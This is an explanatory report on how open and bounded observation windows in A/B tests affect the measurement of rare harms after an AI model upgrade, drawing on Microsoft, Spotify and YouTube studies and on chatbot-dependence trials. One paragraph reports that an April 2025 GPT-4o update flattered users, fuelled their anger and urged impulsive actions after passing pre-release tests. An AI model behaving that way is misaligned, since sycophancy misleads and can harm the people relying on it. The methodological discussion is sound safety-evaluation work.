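# Open and bounded observation windows for measuring rare harms after an AI model upgrade

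## What are open and bounded observation windows?

An observation window is the span of days over which an experiment counts what happens to each user. The choice of window matters when people join on different days, because by the end some have taken part for two weeks and others for an afternoon. An *open window* counts all of a user's data from first exposure to the end of the test. A *bounded window* counts only the data from a fixed number of days after first exposure, and excludes users who have not completed those days. Both methods come from testing websites, browsers and apps. Companies now test new versions of AI models in much the same way, and they need to learn, among other things, whether the new version produces harmful output more often than the old one.

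### Testing a new model on live users

The experiment is an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to a control group, which keeps the old version, or a treatment group, which gets the new one. Both groups run over the same dates, so holidays, news and other product changes affect them alike. Because assignment is random, if the groups differ by more than chance can explain, the new version is the likely cause. *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019), a guide to software release at Microsoft, advises checking first that the groups have the planned sizes, since a mismatch usually invalidates the comparison.

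A recent example is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that suggests edits as a developer types. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, describes tests of a candidate model against the one in production. Microsoft draws a small fraction of eligible users, splits them equally, and runs most tests for at least 7 days, with a range of 5 to 14. It then counts the suggestions each user accepted or dismissed during the experiment and averages the counts across users. Such counts use an open window whenever some users join after the first day.

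OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar step for ChatGPT. A small number of users try a candidate model, and the company looks at thumbs up and thumbs down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o did well in these tests, but after release it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI says the tests lacked the right signals to detect this behaviour. No choice of window would have helped, because a window only determines which recorded events are counted. A test of harms needs to record *harm events*. A harm event is one model output, or one conversation, judged harmful under a stated definition.

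Companies often release a new version through a staged rollout, giving it to a few users first and widening access step by step while they watch for trouble. According to Spotify's *What is a Rollout?*, the aim is to release safely, and measuring whether the change improved the product is a separate job. Xia and colleagues combine the two by running an A/B test at every stage, first among the product's developers and volunteers, then other employees, then outsiders who asked for early versions, and finally the general public. They warn that people install a new build at different times, which biases the data towards early adopters.

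AI companies also stage their releases. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 and 'Intelligent UI' in ChatGPT*, reported that paying subscribers would get access on 7 October and users of the Free and Go plans from the next day. Such a schedule can't replace random assignment, because subscribers and free users probably ask for different things, and comparing them would mix the model's effects with differences between the users. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) also notes that staged release has had little formal treatment for models whose incoming data keep shifting, including during the comparison period.

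A user's *upgrade time* is the first day on which they could encounter the version under test. Control users need an upgrade time too, so that the analyst knows when to start counting them. This is simple in a browser test, because both groups install the same new build and a hidden switch decides who gets the new feature. Each user's upgrade time is the day they install the build. Users with the same upgrade time form a *cohort*.

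### Estimand, bias, variance and power

The *estimand* is the exact quantity that an analysis estimates. "Extra harm events per user in the first seven days after the upgrade" is one estimand, and "extra harm events per user between the upgrade and the end of the test" is another. The same model can score differently on the two even when both are calculated correctly. *It's About Time* (Ankargren, Frånberg and Schultzberg, 2024), a study from Spotify's experimentation team, criticizes most test designs for never specifying the estimand, so a change of design can alter it without anyone noticing.

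*Bias* is the gap between the estimand and the average estimate a method would give over many repetitions. Suppose a new model causes harm mostly at weekends, but the analyst has data only from weekdays. Her estimate of the harm will be too low, and adding more users will not correct it.

*Variance* measures how much the estimate would differ across repeated random draws of the groups. One random draw of 10,000 users might produce four harm events, and a second draw of the same size, with the same model, might produce nine.

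*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If the new model truly doubles the rate of harm, and 80 out of 100 identical tests would flag the increase, the power is 80 percent. Xia and colleagues give that figure as the usual target, together with a rule of thumb for the number of users it takes:

n = 16σ² / (Δμ)²

Here n is the number of users in each group, μ is the average of the metric in the control group, σ is its standard deviation (the typical distance of a user from that average), and Δ is the smallest relative change the company wants to detect. For a metric with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, detecting a 10 percent change takes 6,400 users per group, and detecting a 5 percent change takes 25,600. Dropping users therefore makes changes harder to detect, especially small ones.

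### Three ways to count the days

*Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (Mahmoudzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a Microsoft study, formally defines the open and bounded windows. Let the test last k days, the bounded window be d days long, and a user upgrade on day e.

- The open window counts days e to k.
- The bounded window counts days e to e + d − 1, provided that e is no later than k − d. Otherwise it counts nothing for that user.

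Ankargren and colleagues add a hybrid, the *cumulative windowed analysis*. It counts each user's data from first exposure on day e through day e + d − 1 or day k, whichever comes first, so it includes users who have not yet reached the maximum of d days. It gives the same result as an open window until some users have passed d days, and if the test runs long enough for nearly all users to reach d days, the result approaches that of a bounded window.

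Ankargren and colleagues call the open window a cumulative metric and the bounded window a windowed metric. Other Spotify material uses the term "closed window".

For example, three users upgrade on days 1, 6 and 12 of a 14-day test with a 7-day window limit. The unit of exposure is the *user-day*, which is one user observed for one day.

| Upgrade day | Open window | Bounded window | Cumulative windowed analysis |
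|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Days 1–14 (14 user-days) | Days 1–7 (7 user-days) | Days 1–7 (7 user-days) |
| 6 | Days 6–14 (9 user-days) | Days 6–12 (7 user-days) | Days 6–12 (7 user-days) |
| 12 | Days 12–14 (3 user-days) | None | Days 12–14 (3 user-days) |
| Total | 26 user-days | 14 user-days | 17 user-days |

The bounded window excludes 12 of the 26 user-days. Three belong to the user who upgraded on day 12, who drops out of the analysis entirely. The other nine are the second week of the user who upgraded on day 1 and the last two days of the user who upgraded on day 6, both of whom stay in the analysis. The cumulative windowed analysis includes the late upgrader but still excludes those nine days.

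If the model gives dangerous advice once, on day 13, the open window counts the event regardless of which of the three users received it. The bounded window does not count it for any of them. The cumulative windowed analysis counts it only if the recipient was the user who upgraded on day 12.

In exchange for those lost days, the bounded window gives every user the same observation time. Under an open window, the first user has 14 days in which to encounter a harmful answer and the third has only 3, so a count of harm events per user combines very different lengths of exposure. Spotify's *How to Write an Experimentation Platform RFP for Observation Windows*, a guide for buyers of testing software, explains that if both groups contain a similar mix of long and short observation, the mixture adds variance but doesn't bias the estimated difference between two models. Bias enters when the mix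 differs between the groups, for instance because the new version changes when people become active.

### What companies do

Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues write that experimentation teams have settled on different methods, and that their own team mostly uses open windows. LaunchDarkly, which sells release and testing software, also sets no window by default, but it cautions that people who join near the end have less time to produce the event being measured. If a purchase usually takes three days, for example, most people who enter in the last two days will lower the measured purchase rate. Customers can therefore switch on a fixed window, and the software then excludes anyone who has not completed it.

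That setting can determine whether a release is kept or withdrawn. LaunchDarkly uses the term "guarded rollout" for a release that its software monitors and can reverse. Users with unfinished windows do not count towards the rollout's minimum sample. If too few users have finished their windows when the rollout ends, the software extends it, and if there are still too few after the extension, it withdraws the change.

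Spotify's *Lesson 3*, part of the manual for the company's testing platform, gives nearly the opposite advice to Microsoft's. It recommends fixed windows for lasting identities, such as logged-in users, and unlimited counting for short-lived ones, such as anonymous visitors whom a site knows only by a browser cookie. With fixed windows, a company that can wait for a clean final answer should include only completed windows, while one that needs early warning can include people partway through. Spotify describes this second approach, the cumulative windowed analysis, as common for guardrail metrics, the measures that a change must not make worse. A rate of harmful output is clearly a guardrail metric, so even a firm that prefers bounded windows for its main results might well not use one for this rate.

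### The running example

The examples throughout use one simple 14-day test with a 7-day bounded window. The same number of users enters each group every day, and everyone stays active from the upgrade to the end of the test. The set-up comes from Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, who say these test and window lengths are the most common setting at Microsoft.

Under this rule, the bounded window includes users who upgrade on days 1 to 7 and excludes those who upgrade on days 8 to 14, who make up half of all users. Day 8 is excluded, even though days 8 to 14 are seven calendar days, because people upgrade partway through a day. Someone who upgrades at 9 a.m. on day 8 completes seven full days at 9 a.m. on day 15, after the test has ended.

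Real users rarely arrive at the even pace assumed in the example. Ankargren and colleagues find that an exponential curve, with many arrivals at the start and a gradual decline afterward, often describes arrivals well. In an early-stage test of Office 365, Xia and colleagues estimated that a second week would bring in only about 20 percent more users. With arrivals like those, a bounded window would lose far fewer users than the half it loses in the example.

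The other doubtful assumption is that everyone stays. It implies that the model version doesn't affect whether people come back, and Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues tell analysts to test whether it does before relying on the framework. This is a concern when measuring harms because a person who receives an alarming answer may stop using the product.

### Why rare harms may change the answer

For an ordinary product metric, such as suggestions accepted per day, almost every user supplies data on almost every active day, so plenty of evidence remains when half the users drop out. Even so, the Microsoft researchers judged that the statistical power lost by using bounded windows generally mattered more than the small bias the windows removed.

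The open window's extra data seems even more valuable for rare harms than for ordinary metrics, because there are so few events to lose. In the running example, more than half of all user-days fall outside the bounded window. If harm events are spread evenly and a group has six of them, the bounded window keeps about three on average, and by chance it may keep only one. But the extra events in the open window come from people at different stages of getting used to the model, so if the risk of harm rises or falls after the upgrade, the larger count may not measure what the company intended.

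It is therefore unclear whether the preference for open windows also holds for rare harms, and no published study appears to have tested this on AI systems. The relevant evidence comes from ordinary A/B tests, the statistics of rare events, and drug safety, where researchers have long had to compare patients they followed for unequal lengths of time.

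## What did Microsoft find when it compared the two windows?

Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, who prefer open windows, knew of no earlier study that weighed the two methods' bias against their power. They first analyzed an idealized two-week test in theory and found that each window was biased under some conditions. They then examined data from the Bing search engine and the Edge browser.

Who is eligible for a test depends on how people get the new version. Everyone who visits Bing can encounter a change as soon as Microsoft puts it on its servers, so a Bing test has a *fixed target population*. Edge users have to install a new version first, so an Edge test has an *evolving target population* that grows as people upgrade.

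### The outcome model and the double average

One equation describes what happens to user u on day t:

Y_u(t) = R_u(t) × [Z_u τ_u(t) + c_u(t) + ε]

Y is the outcome, for instance the number of harmful answers the user receives that day. R is 1 if the user is active and 0 otherwise, so Y is always 0 for an inactive user. The term c is the expected outcome under the old version, and τ is the amount the new version adds. Z is 1 for the treatment group and 0 for the control group, and ε is random noise. The equation comes from *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same people.

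Wang and colleagues assume that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other people have. They consider this reasonable for search engines and operating systems but doubtful for social media, where users talk to each other. They also assume that the new version doesn't change the days on which people are active. In Microsoft's experience, visiting patterns rarely change during a test.

All the formal results concern one type of metric, the *double average*. The analyst averages the outcome over each user's active days, and then averages those figures over users:

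m_u = Σ Y_u(t) / Σ R_u(t)

M = (1/N) Σ m_u

The estimated effect is the treatment group's M minus the control group's M. The window determines which days enter the first line and which users enter the second.

Suppose one user receives one harmful answer in 2 active days and another receives one in 10. Their personal averages are 0.5 and 0.1, so the double average is 0.3. A *pooled rate*, which divides all harm events by all user-days, would be 2/12, or about 0.17. The double average is higher because it counts both users equally, even though one has only 2 days of data. Equal weighting matters a great deal under an open window, where late upgraders have only a few days of data.

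### When the effect is constant, or differs at weekends

If the new version adds the same amount, τ, every day for every user, both windows give an unbiased estimate. Each treated user's average rises by τ whether it covers 3 days or 14, so the choice of days doesn't change the expected difference between the groups.

The two windows give different results when the effect varies with the calendar. The researchers model this by adding an extra effect, τ′, on Saturdays and Sundays. The effect might vary this way if people bring an AI model work questions during the week and personal troubles at the weekend. Weekends are two days in seven, so the true average effect is τ + (2/7)τ′. An analysis is biased if the double average gives weekends a total weight other than 2/7.

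For the fixed population, the researchers assume that each user is active on any given day with the same probability p, and joins the test on their first active day. The open window is then unbiased because it covers all 14 days, including 4 weekend days, and a user's active days are equally likely to fall on any of the 14.

The bounded window is slightly biased here because it gives too much weight to each user's first day. The user is active on that day by definition, but supplies data on the other six only by coming back. In a test that starts on a Monday, most first days are weekdays, so the estimate gives weekends too little weight. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues put the worst-case underestimate at 0.064τ′. A test that starts on a Friday has the opposite bias.

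The open window also has lower variance in a fixed population, although the paper is inconsistent about how much lower. According to the text, the bounded variance is more than 50 percent higher than the open variance. According to a figure caption, the open variance is more than 50 percent lower than the bounded variance, which would make the bounded variance more than double the open variance. The text is consistent with the formulas, which give a bounded variance between about 1.5 and 2 times the open variance when there is no weekend effect, depending on how often people are active. Even with unrealistically large weekend effects, the researchers find that the open variance is at least 20 percent lower.

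### Where the 0.19 comes from

For the evolving population, the researchers assume, as in the running example, that users upgrade at a steady rate and are active every day. Here the bounded window is the unbiased one. Any seven consecutive days include exactly two weekend days, so every user in the analysis has the correct share of weekend days, whatever day they upgraded.

Many users contribute incomplete weeks under an open window. A 14-day test that starts on a Monday ends on a Sunday, so people who upgrade in the last two days contribute only weekend data.

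| Upgrade day | Days counted | Weekend days | Weekend share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Monday) | 14 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 13 | 4 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 11 | 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 6 (Saturday) | 9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 7 (Sunday) | 8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 13 (Saturday) | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
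| 14 (Sunday) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The 14 shares add up to 6.7. Because the cohorts are the same size and the double average gives every user equal weight, the average weekend share is 6.7/14, or 0.48. The true share is 2/7, or 0.29, so the open window overestimates the effect by 0.19τ′.

Suppose a new model adds 1 harm event per 1,000 user-days on weekdays and 3 at weekends, so τ is 1 and τ′ is 2. The true average is 1.57 extra events per 1,000 user-days. The open-window estimate would average 1.96, about a quarter too high. If the same test started on a Friday, it would end on a Thursday. The late upgraders would then contribute only weekday data, and the estimate would average about 1.36.

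A longer test reduces the bias slowly. The researchers calculate that it is still 0.11τ′ after 28 days, because people keep upgrading and the last group to upgrade always has incomplete weeks.

The metric causes about half of the 14-day bias. In this example, the open window contains 105 user-days per daily entrant, 40 of them at weekends. A pooled rate would therefore have a weekend share of 0.38 and a bias of about 0.10τ′. It would count someone who upgrades on the last Sunday as one user-day in 105, instead of one user in 14.

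Medical researchers face a more general form of the problem when patients enrol on different dates and risk changes over time. *Causal inference with staggered entries and effects that change over calendar time* (Gasparollo and Stensrud, 2026) shows that the usual adjustment for enrolment date often fails to solve it.

### How much precision the bounded window loses

The variance calculation uses the same cohorts. Let N users enter each group every day, and let σ² be the variance of one user's outcome on one day. Averaging over m days divides the variance by m, and averaging over users divides it again by the number of users.

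With a bounded window, every user has 7 days, so a personal average has variance σ²/7. There are 7N such users in each group, which gives σ²/(49N). The variance of a difference between two independent groups is the sum of their variances:

Bounded variance = 2σ²/(49N) ≈ 0.041σ²/N

With an open window, a user may have anything from 14 days to 1, so the variance of a personal average runs from σ²/14 to σ². The mean over the 14 cohorts is σ² × (1/14 + 1/13 + … + 1)/14, or 3.25σ²/14. Dividing by the 14N users in each group and adding the two groups gives:

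Open variance = 6.5σ²/(196N) ≈ 0.033σ²/N

Since 2/49 equals 8/196, the ratio of bounded to open variance is 8 to 6.5, so the bounded variance is about 23 percent higher. The gap is modest for a method that discards half the users and more than half the user-days. The double average again keeps it small, because the extra users in the open window include people with one or two days of data, whose personal averages are very noisy.

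The open window also has some added variance, 0.76τ′²/(196N), because its treated users differ in how many weekends they have seen. This would cancel the open window's advantage only if the weekend effect were about 1.4σ, which is much larger than a company is likely to see in an ordinary product metric.

More seriously, the calculation ignores lasting differences between users. It treats each day's noise as independent, but someone who had a busy Monday will often have a busy Tuesday. Li and Yu (2024), in *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments*, measured the effect in 500 experiments at YouTube. Running a test for 14 days instead of 1 narrowed the confidence interval (the range of plausible values around an estimate) by 58 percent for crashes, but by only 24 percent for the number of daily active users. A fresh sample of people each day would have narrowed it by 73 percent.

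Their formula for the width after T days, relative to the width after one day, is:

√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T)

Here ρ is the correlation between the same user's outcomes on two different days. The YouTube figures imply a ρ of about 0.11 for crashes and 0.55 for daily active users. Neither team applied this formula to the choice of window. In the running example, the bounded variance is about 50 percent higher than the open variance for a metric that behaves like crashes, and nearly 90 percent higher for one that behaves like daily active users. When a user's outcomes are similar from day to day, extra days add little information, so the open window benefits from having twice as many users. The 23 percent is therefore close to the smallest loss a bounded window would have on a double average under this pattern of upgrades.

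### The simulations on Bing and Edge

The researchers next tested both windows on records from 13 million Bing users and from 5 million Edge devices whose owners had agreed to share data. They kept the real activity and outcomes, randomly assigned users to two groups, and added an artificial effect to one group. Because they had chosen the effect, they could check each window's estimate against it. They repeated the random assignment 500 times at each of several sample sizes.

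In one simulation, Microsoft's researchers raised the metric by 1 percent every day. Both windows gave estimates centred on 1 percent, matching the mathematical prediction. For both products, the open window had more statistical power at the same share of the available data. The researchers describe both metrics as very noisy and expect the gap in power to be wider for less noisy ones.

In Microsoft's other simulation, the new version raised the metric by 1 percent on weekdays and 11 percent at weekends. On Bing, the two windows gave almost the same estimate. On Edge, with half the data, the open window gave 3.85 percent and the bounded window 3.65 percent. The correct long-run figure was 3.8 percent, so the open window, supposedly the biased method, was closer.

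That result is weak evidence about which window is more accurate, because the intervals around the two estimates overlapped heavily. But it does show that the simple model fits poorly. For a weekend effect this large, the model predicts that the open window would give about 5.8 percent in a two-week test starting on a Monday, or 2.8 percent in one starting on a Friday. The actual estimate was off by 0.05 points. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues accept that real Edge users probably behave in more complicated ways than the model allows. One likely reason for the poor fit is that people don't upgrade at an even pace. If most people upgrade early, most of them supply complete weeks, and the few who upgrade in the last days have little effect on the estimate.

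### The translation test

The last piece of evidence is a real experiment that Microsoft ran on its Edge browser in early 2018. The experiment tested a feature that offered to translate a web page when the page's language differed from that of the user's operating system. It ran for 28 days and included over 25 million users worldwide. Partway through, a fault occurred whose effect varied over time.

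The metric was the double average of browser problem reports, so this is the paper's closest thing to a test of harms. The treatment increased the reports, and the open window had more power to detect the increase and gave a slightly higher estimate than the bounded window. The researchers attribute the higher estimate to the evolving population, and its direction matches their model for a Monday start. But the true effect in a real experiment is unknown, so we can't tell which estimate was more accurate. The researchers don't discuss how rare the problem reports were, and 25 million users would produce many reports even if they were quite rare.

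### Why they recommend the open window

The recommendation rests largely on the experience of Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues, who report analysing dozens of metrics in many experiments over several years, using both windows. They found that the open window had more power, that the two estimates were similar for practical purposes, and that the bias did not change decisions about whether to release a feature. They publish no figures for this wider set. They also advise analysts to break results down by date so they don't miss a large effect confined to certain days.

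The mathematics alone would not justify the advice for very large tests, because adding users reduces variance but not bias. A common measure of total error, mean squared error, is the squared bias plus the variance. In the running example with a Monday start and a weekend effect one hundredth the size of σ, the open window has the larger mean squared error once more than about 2,100 users enter each group per day. Lasting differences between users raise that threshold, but a test with millions of users would still exceed it. The case for open windows therefore depends on the bias being much smaller in practice than in the model, as it was in the Edge simulation.

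Ting and Hung (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Long-Term Experimentation*, ask whether a company should accept bias in return for precision when it makes a long series of releases. In their model, a bias that shrinks every estimate towards zero is worth accepting if it improves the ratio of signal to noise. A bias towards the wrong goal is more dangerous, because the loss grows with the square of the bias but only in proportion to the noise. They do not discuss windows, but the weekend bias could be of this second kind, since a company that started every test on a Monday and used open windows would repeatedly favour changes that work well at weekends.

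### What they left untested

The formal comparison covers only double averages. Mahmoudzadeh and colleagues left other metrics for future work, including proportions and single averages, which add up each user's outcomes without dividing by active days. They also wanted to study heavy and light users separately, and to study learning effects, which are changes in how people respond as they get used to a change. Later research has addressed some of these topics, mostly without comparing the two windows.

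The earlier paper by Wang and colleagues is the most useful work on heavy users. They give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would reach about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users, although heavy users are only half the population. For single averages in a fixed population, doubling the length of the test roughly halves the resulting bias. Wang and colleagues also propose a correction that recalculates the estimate with each day left out in turn. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.333, it reduced the size of the average error from 0.022 to about 0.002.

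Their formula suggests that a bounded window makes the problem worse, though they don't compare windows. In the 14-day test, a bounded window includes only people who appear in the first week. Someone active one day in ten has a 52 percent chance of appearing by then, compared with 77 percent over the full two weeks. If a new model harms occasional users more than regular ones, for instance because they are less practised at spotting its mistakes, a bounded window would include fewer of the people most at risk.

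In *Novelty and Primacy*, Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) developed a test for learning effects that compares the earlier and later parts of each user's time in an experiment. It can detect a changing effect, but they did not use it to choose between the windows. Ankargren and colleagues compared the windows for totals per user, which are single averages. They concluded that neither window is better in general, and that an open window can even lose power as more data arrive.

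Microsoft's advice has since become more qualified. In *Case studies from a methodologist on an experimentation platform team*, a later talk from the company's experimentation group, Cosgrove calls bounded windows "safer" for analyses that combine several steps of a staged rollout and for sequential tests, which analysts may check repeatedly as data arrive. In Cosgrove's simulations, combining the steps estimated a constant effect well but a changing one poorly, because new users diluted the results from existing ones. The software company Atlassian uses bounded windows for its sequential tests. In *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, Ho and Thomas (2026) describe a system that includes each user's result only after a fixed period, such as seven days, and ignores that user's later data, so every check adds a new set of users.

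No published study appears to have compared the two windows on proportions, and this remains the largest gap for anyone measuring harms. A company may well want to know what share of users received at least one dangerous answer. That share rises the longer each user is observed, even if the daily risk never changes.

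## What does each window measure when an effect changes after the upgrade?

The number of harm events per user, like the share of users harmed, grows with the length of observation even when the daily risk is constant. The daily risk may also change after an upgrade. A new model might mislead people most on the day they first use it, or it might make them more reliant on it over several weeks. Ankargren and colleagues worked out what each method measures when an effect changes over time.

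### The effect curve

Let s be the number of days since a user's first exposure. Then δ(s) is the amount the new version adds to the outcome at that point, and Δ(s) is the running total:

Δ(s) = ∫₀ˢ δ(x) dx

Suppose a new model adds 3 harmful answers per 1,000 users on their first day, 2 on their second, 1 on their third and none later. The running total rises from 3 to 5 to 6, then stays at 6.

This curve depends on time since the upgrade rather than on the calendar, as Microsoft's weekend effect did, so two people who upgrade a week apart go through the same curve a week apart. Ankargren and colleagues also assume that users don't affect one another, that everyone gets the version they were assigned, and that early upgraders are no different from late ones. The last assumption is doubtful for AI products, and some of the results below depend on it.

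### What the three methods estimate

Suppose the analyst looks at the data k days after the test began. Let f(e) be the share of all users who upgrade on day e, F(k) the share who have upgraded by day k, and d the length of the bounded window. For totals per user, counted daily, the three estimands are:

- Open window: Σ f(e) Δ(k − e) / F(k), summed over all upgrade days up to k.
- Bounded window: Δ(d).
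- Cumulative windowed analysis: [F(k − d) Δ(d) + Σ f(e) Δ(k − e)] / F(k), with the sum covering only upgrade days after k − d.

The open window averages the running totals of everyone who has upgraded, and some of those users upgraded more recently than others. The bounded window measures everyone d days after their upgrade. The cumulative windowed analysis combines the d-day total for users who have completed the window with partial totals for everyone else.

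Only the open window's formula includes the stopping day k and the adoption pattern f. The table shows how much they matter by applying both formulas, with a 7-day limit, to one of the curves that Ankargren and colleagues use. On this curve, the effect starts at 0.1 events per user per day and shrinks by about 10 percent a day, so each user would eventually have one extra event. Under slow adoption, about 5 percent of the remaining users upgrade each day. Under fast adoption, about a third do.

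| Day of analysis | Open, slow adoption | Open, fast adoption | Cumulative windowed, slow | Cumulative windowed, fast | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 | No result yet |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The open window's result ranges from 0.30 to 0.84, even though the model is the same in every cell. A company that tested one model for 14 days and an identical one for 21 could easily conclude that the second was more harmful. Flynn's *Stop the Count!* recommends time limits partly because they make experiments of different lengths easier to compare.

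Dividing events by user-days gives the same pooled rate under both windows if the new model adds the same number of harm events to every user-day. If the daily effect changes, the rates still differ. In the running example, the open window contains 105 user-days per daily entrant, with 77 in users' first seven days and 28 in their second seven. Suppose the new model adds 4 harm events per 1,000 user-days, but only during the first seven days after an upgrade. The bounded window gives an increase of 4 and the open window gives 2.9. If the same harm begins only on a user's eighth day, the open window gives 1.1 and the bounded window gives zero, however many users take part.

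### How more data can lower power

An open window can also become less likely to detect an effect as the test goes on. A test usually raises an alarm when Z, the estimated difference divided by its standard error, passes a set cutoff. Extra days alter Z by changing the amount of noise, adding any further effect on existing users, and bringing in new users. Ankargren and colleagues prove that power falls when the added noise outweighs the other two changes.

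Their example has 1,000 users, split equally between treatment and control. Half enter on day 0 and half on day 7. The new version adds 0.05 a day to each user's total for seven days and adds nothing after that, while the variance of each user's total keeps growing by 2 a day. The table gives the expected Z and the power of a one-sided test with a 5 percent false alarm rate.

| Day | Open window: Z | Open window: power | 7-day bounded window: Z | 7-day bounded window: power |
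|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.05 | 27% | 1.05 | 27% |
| 14 | 1.21 | 33% | 1.48 | 43% |
| 21 | 0.94 | 24% | 1.48 | 43% |
| 28 | 0.79 | 20% | 1.48 | 43% |

By day 14, every user has completed the seven days in which the new version has an effect. The true gap between the groups then stays at 0.35 per user, but an open window keeps adding noise to the totals, so it has less statistical power after four weeks than after one.

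These figures differ from the ones Ankargren and colleagues published. Their formula and graph for this example divide by the variance instead of the standard error, which makes the signal appear to weaken from day 7. The table uses the standard error, as their general theorem does. With that correction, the open window gains power until day 14 and still loses power afterward.

The result depends on the effect fading. When an effect is constant, extra days help, as they did in the YouTube experiments that Li and Yu analysed. The loss should also be smaller for a harm that the old version almost never causes, because the days after the effect ends add hardly any events, and so little noise, to either group.

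Ankargren and colleagues also ran two simulations, each with 700 users, a 21-day test, a 7-day window limit and 10,000 repetitions. In one, most users arrived early and the effect faded within a few days of exposure. The open window had high power at first but steadily lost it. The cumulative windowed analysis had the same early power and lost much less of it. The bounded window gave no result until day 7. It then had less power than the cumulative windowed analysis, but their power later converged.

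In the other simulation, the effect was concentrated around the sixth day after exposure, and users arrived at an increasing rate throughout the test. For the first five days, the open window and the cumulative windowed analysis detected the effect about as often as they would have raised a false alarm. The bounded window had more power than either from its first result onward, because it included only users who had reached the sixth day, while new arrivals kept diluting the effect in the other two.

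The researchers say they did not design the simulations to show that one method is best. Both simulations favour a 7-day limit to some extent, because the effect in each is nearly over by the seventh day. If the effect had begun on day 10, the ranking would have been reversed, because a 7-day bounded window would have ended before the effect began.

### The exception for detecting errors

Despite these problems, Ankargren and colleagues recommend counting from first exposure when the aim is to catch errors. Their example is the share of users whose app crashes. The company wants to know quickly whether crashes have become more common, so that it can stop the test, and it doesn't much care when each crash happens.

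A bounded window is awkward for catching regressions because the company has to choose its length before it knows when the fault will appear. More people encounter the fault while the company waits for users to complete a long window, but a short window may close before the fault appears. They therefore suggest open windows or cumulative windowed analyses for catching regressions, and bounded windows for measuring the size of an effect and deciding whether to keep a change.

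Harmful output from an AI model resembles the crash example, but the case for early counting is probably stronger, since a dangerous answer can do more damage than a crash. The two early-warning methods are not interchangeable, because a cumulative windowed analysis with a 7-day limit misses any harm that begins on a user's eighth day. Detecting that harm requires the open window or a longer limit.

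The choice between an open and a bounded window matters less for products that people use briefly. If half of all users never return after their first week and 95 percent never return after their second, an open window contains very little late data and measures much the same thing as a bounded one. This pattern fits people who try a chatbot twice, but not those who confide in it every evening.

### How quickly AI harms appear

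No published study appears to have tracked the daily rate of harmful outputs after a model upgrade. The closest evidence concerns people's emotional ties to chatbots, and it suggests that different harms change over time in different ways.

Some distress probably peaks at the upgrade. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarizes research in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported intense feelings of loss when company policies or technical changes abruptly altered it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites reports of "genuine grief" after companies removed a chatbot's affectionate behaviour or started charging for it. These accounts show that the change itself can cause distress, in which case the first days after an upgrade would matter most. They come from people who were already attached to a chatbot, and they don't show how common the distress is or how fast it fades.

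The best evidence on slower changes comes from a randomized trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to discuss either emotional topics or politics with one of five variants of the same Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Participants talked to their variant for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table gives differences between groups in points on 100-point scales.

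| Difference measured | Start of trial | End of trial |
|---|---|---|
| How much more engaging users found relationship-seeking variants than relationship-avoiding ones | 11 | 4 |
| Extra reliance on the AI from emotional rather than political conversations | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Extra comfort with sharing personal information, from emotional rather than political conversations | 4.2 | 9.3 |

A short window would overstate the lasting appeal of a warmer model and understate its effect on reliance. About 70 percent of the final gap in reliance was present after the first week, compared with less than half of the final gap in comfort with sharing personal information.

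Sadness at the end of conversations also rose, by about 2 points a week across all the variants and slightly faster for the warmer ones. Most of that rise came in the last week, and the approaching loss of daily access may explain some of it. Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once. A month later, a relationship-seeking variant had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship, while four weeks of use had raised that wish by about 6 points. Repeated use seems to matter, although the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

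Another four-week trial gives less information about timing. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether it used text or voice. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the average changes over the month.

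*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a result from that trial based on a randomized comparison. Among people assigned to personal conversations, the preference for talking to a human about personal issues fell by 10.3 percent over the 28 days, and the preference for talking to an AI rose by 11.6 percent. Preferences hardly changed among people assigned to non-personal topics. The researchers asked about preferences only at the start and the end, so they can't tell when during the 28 days the shift happened.

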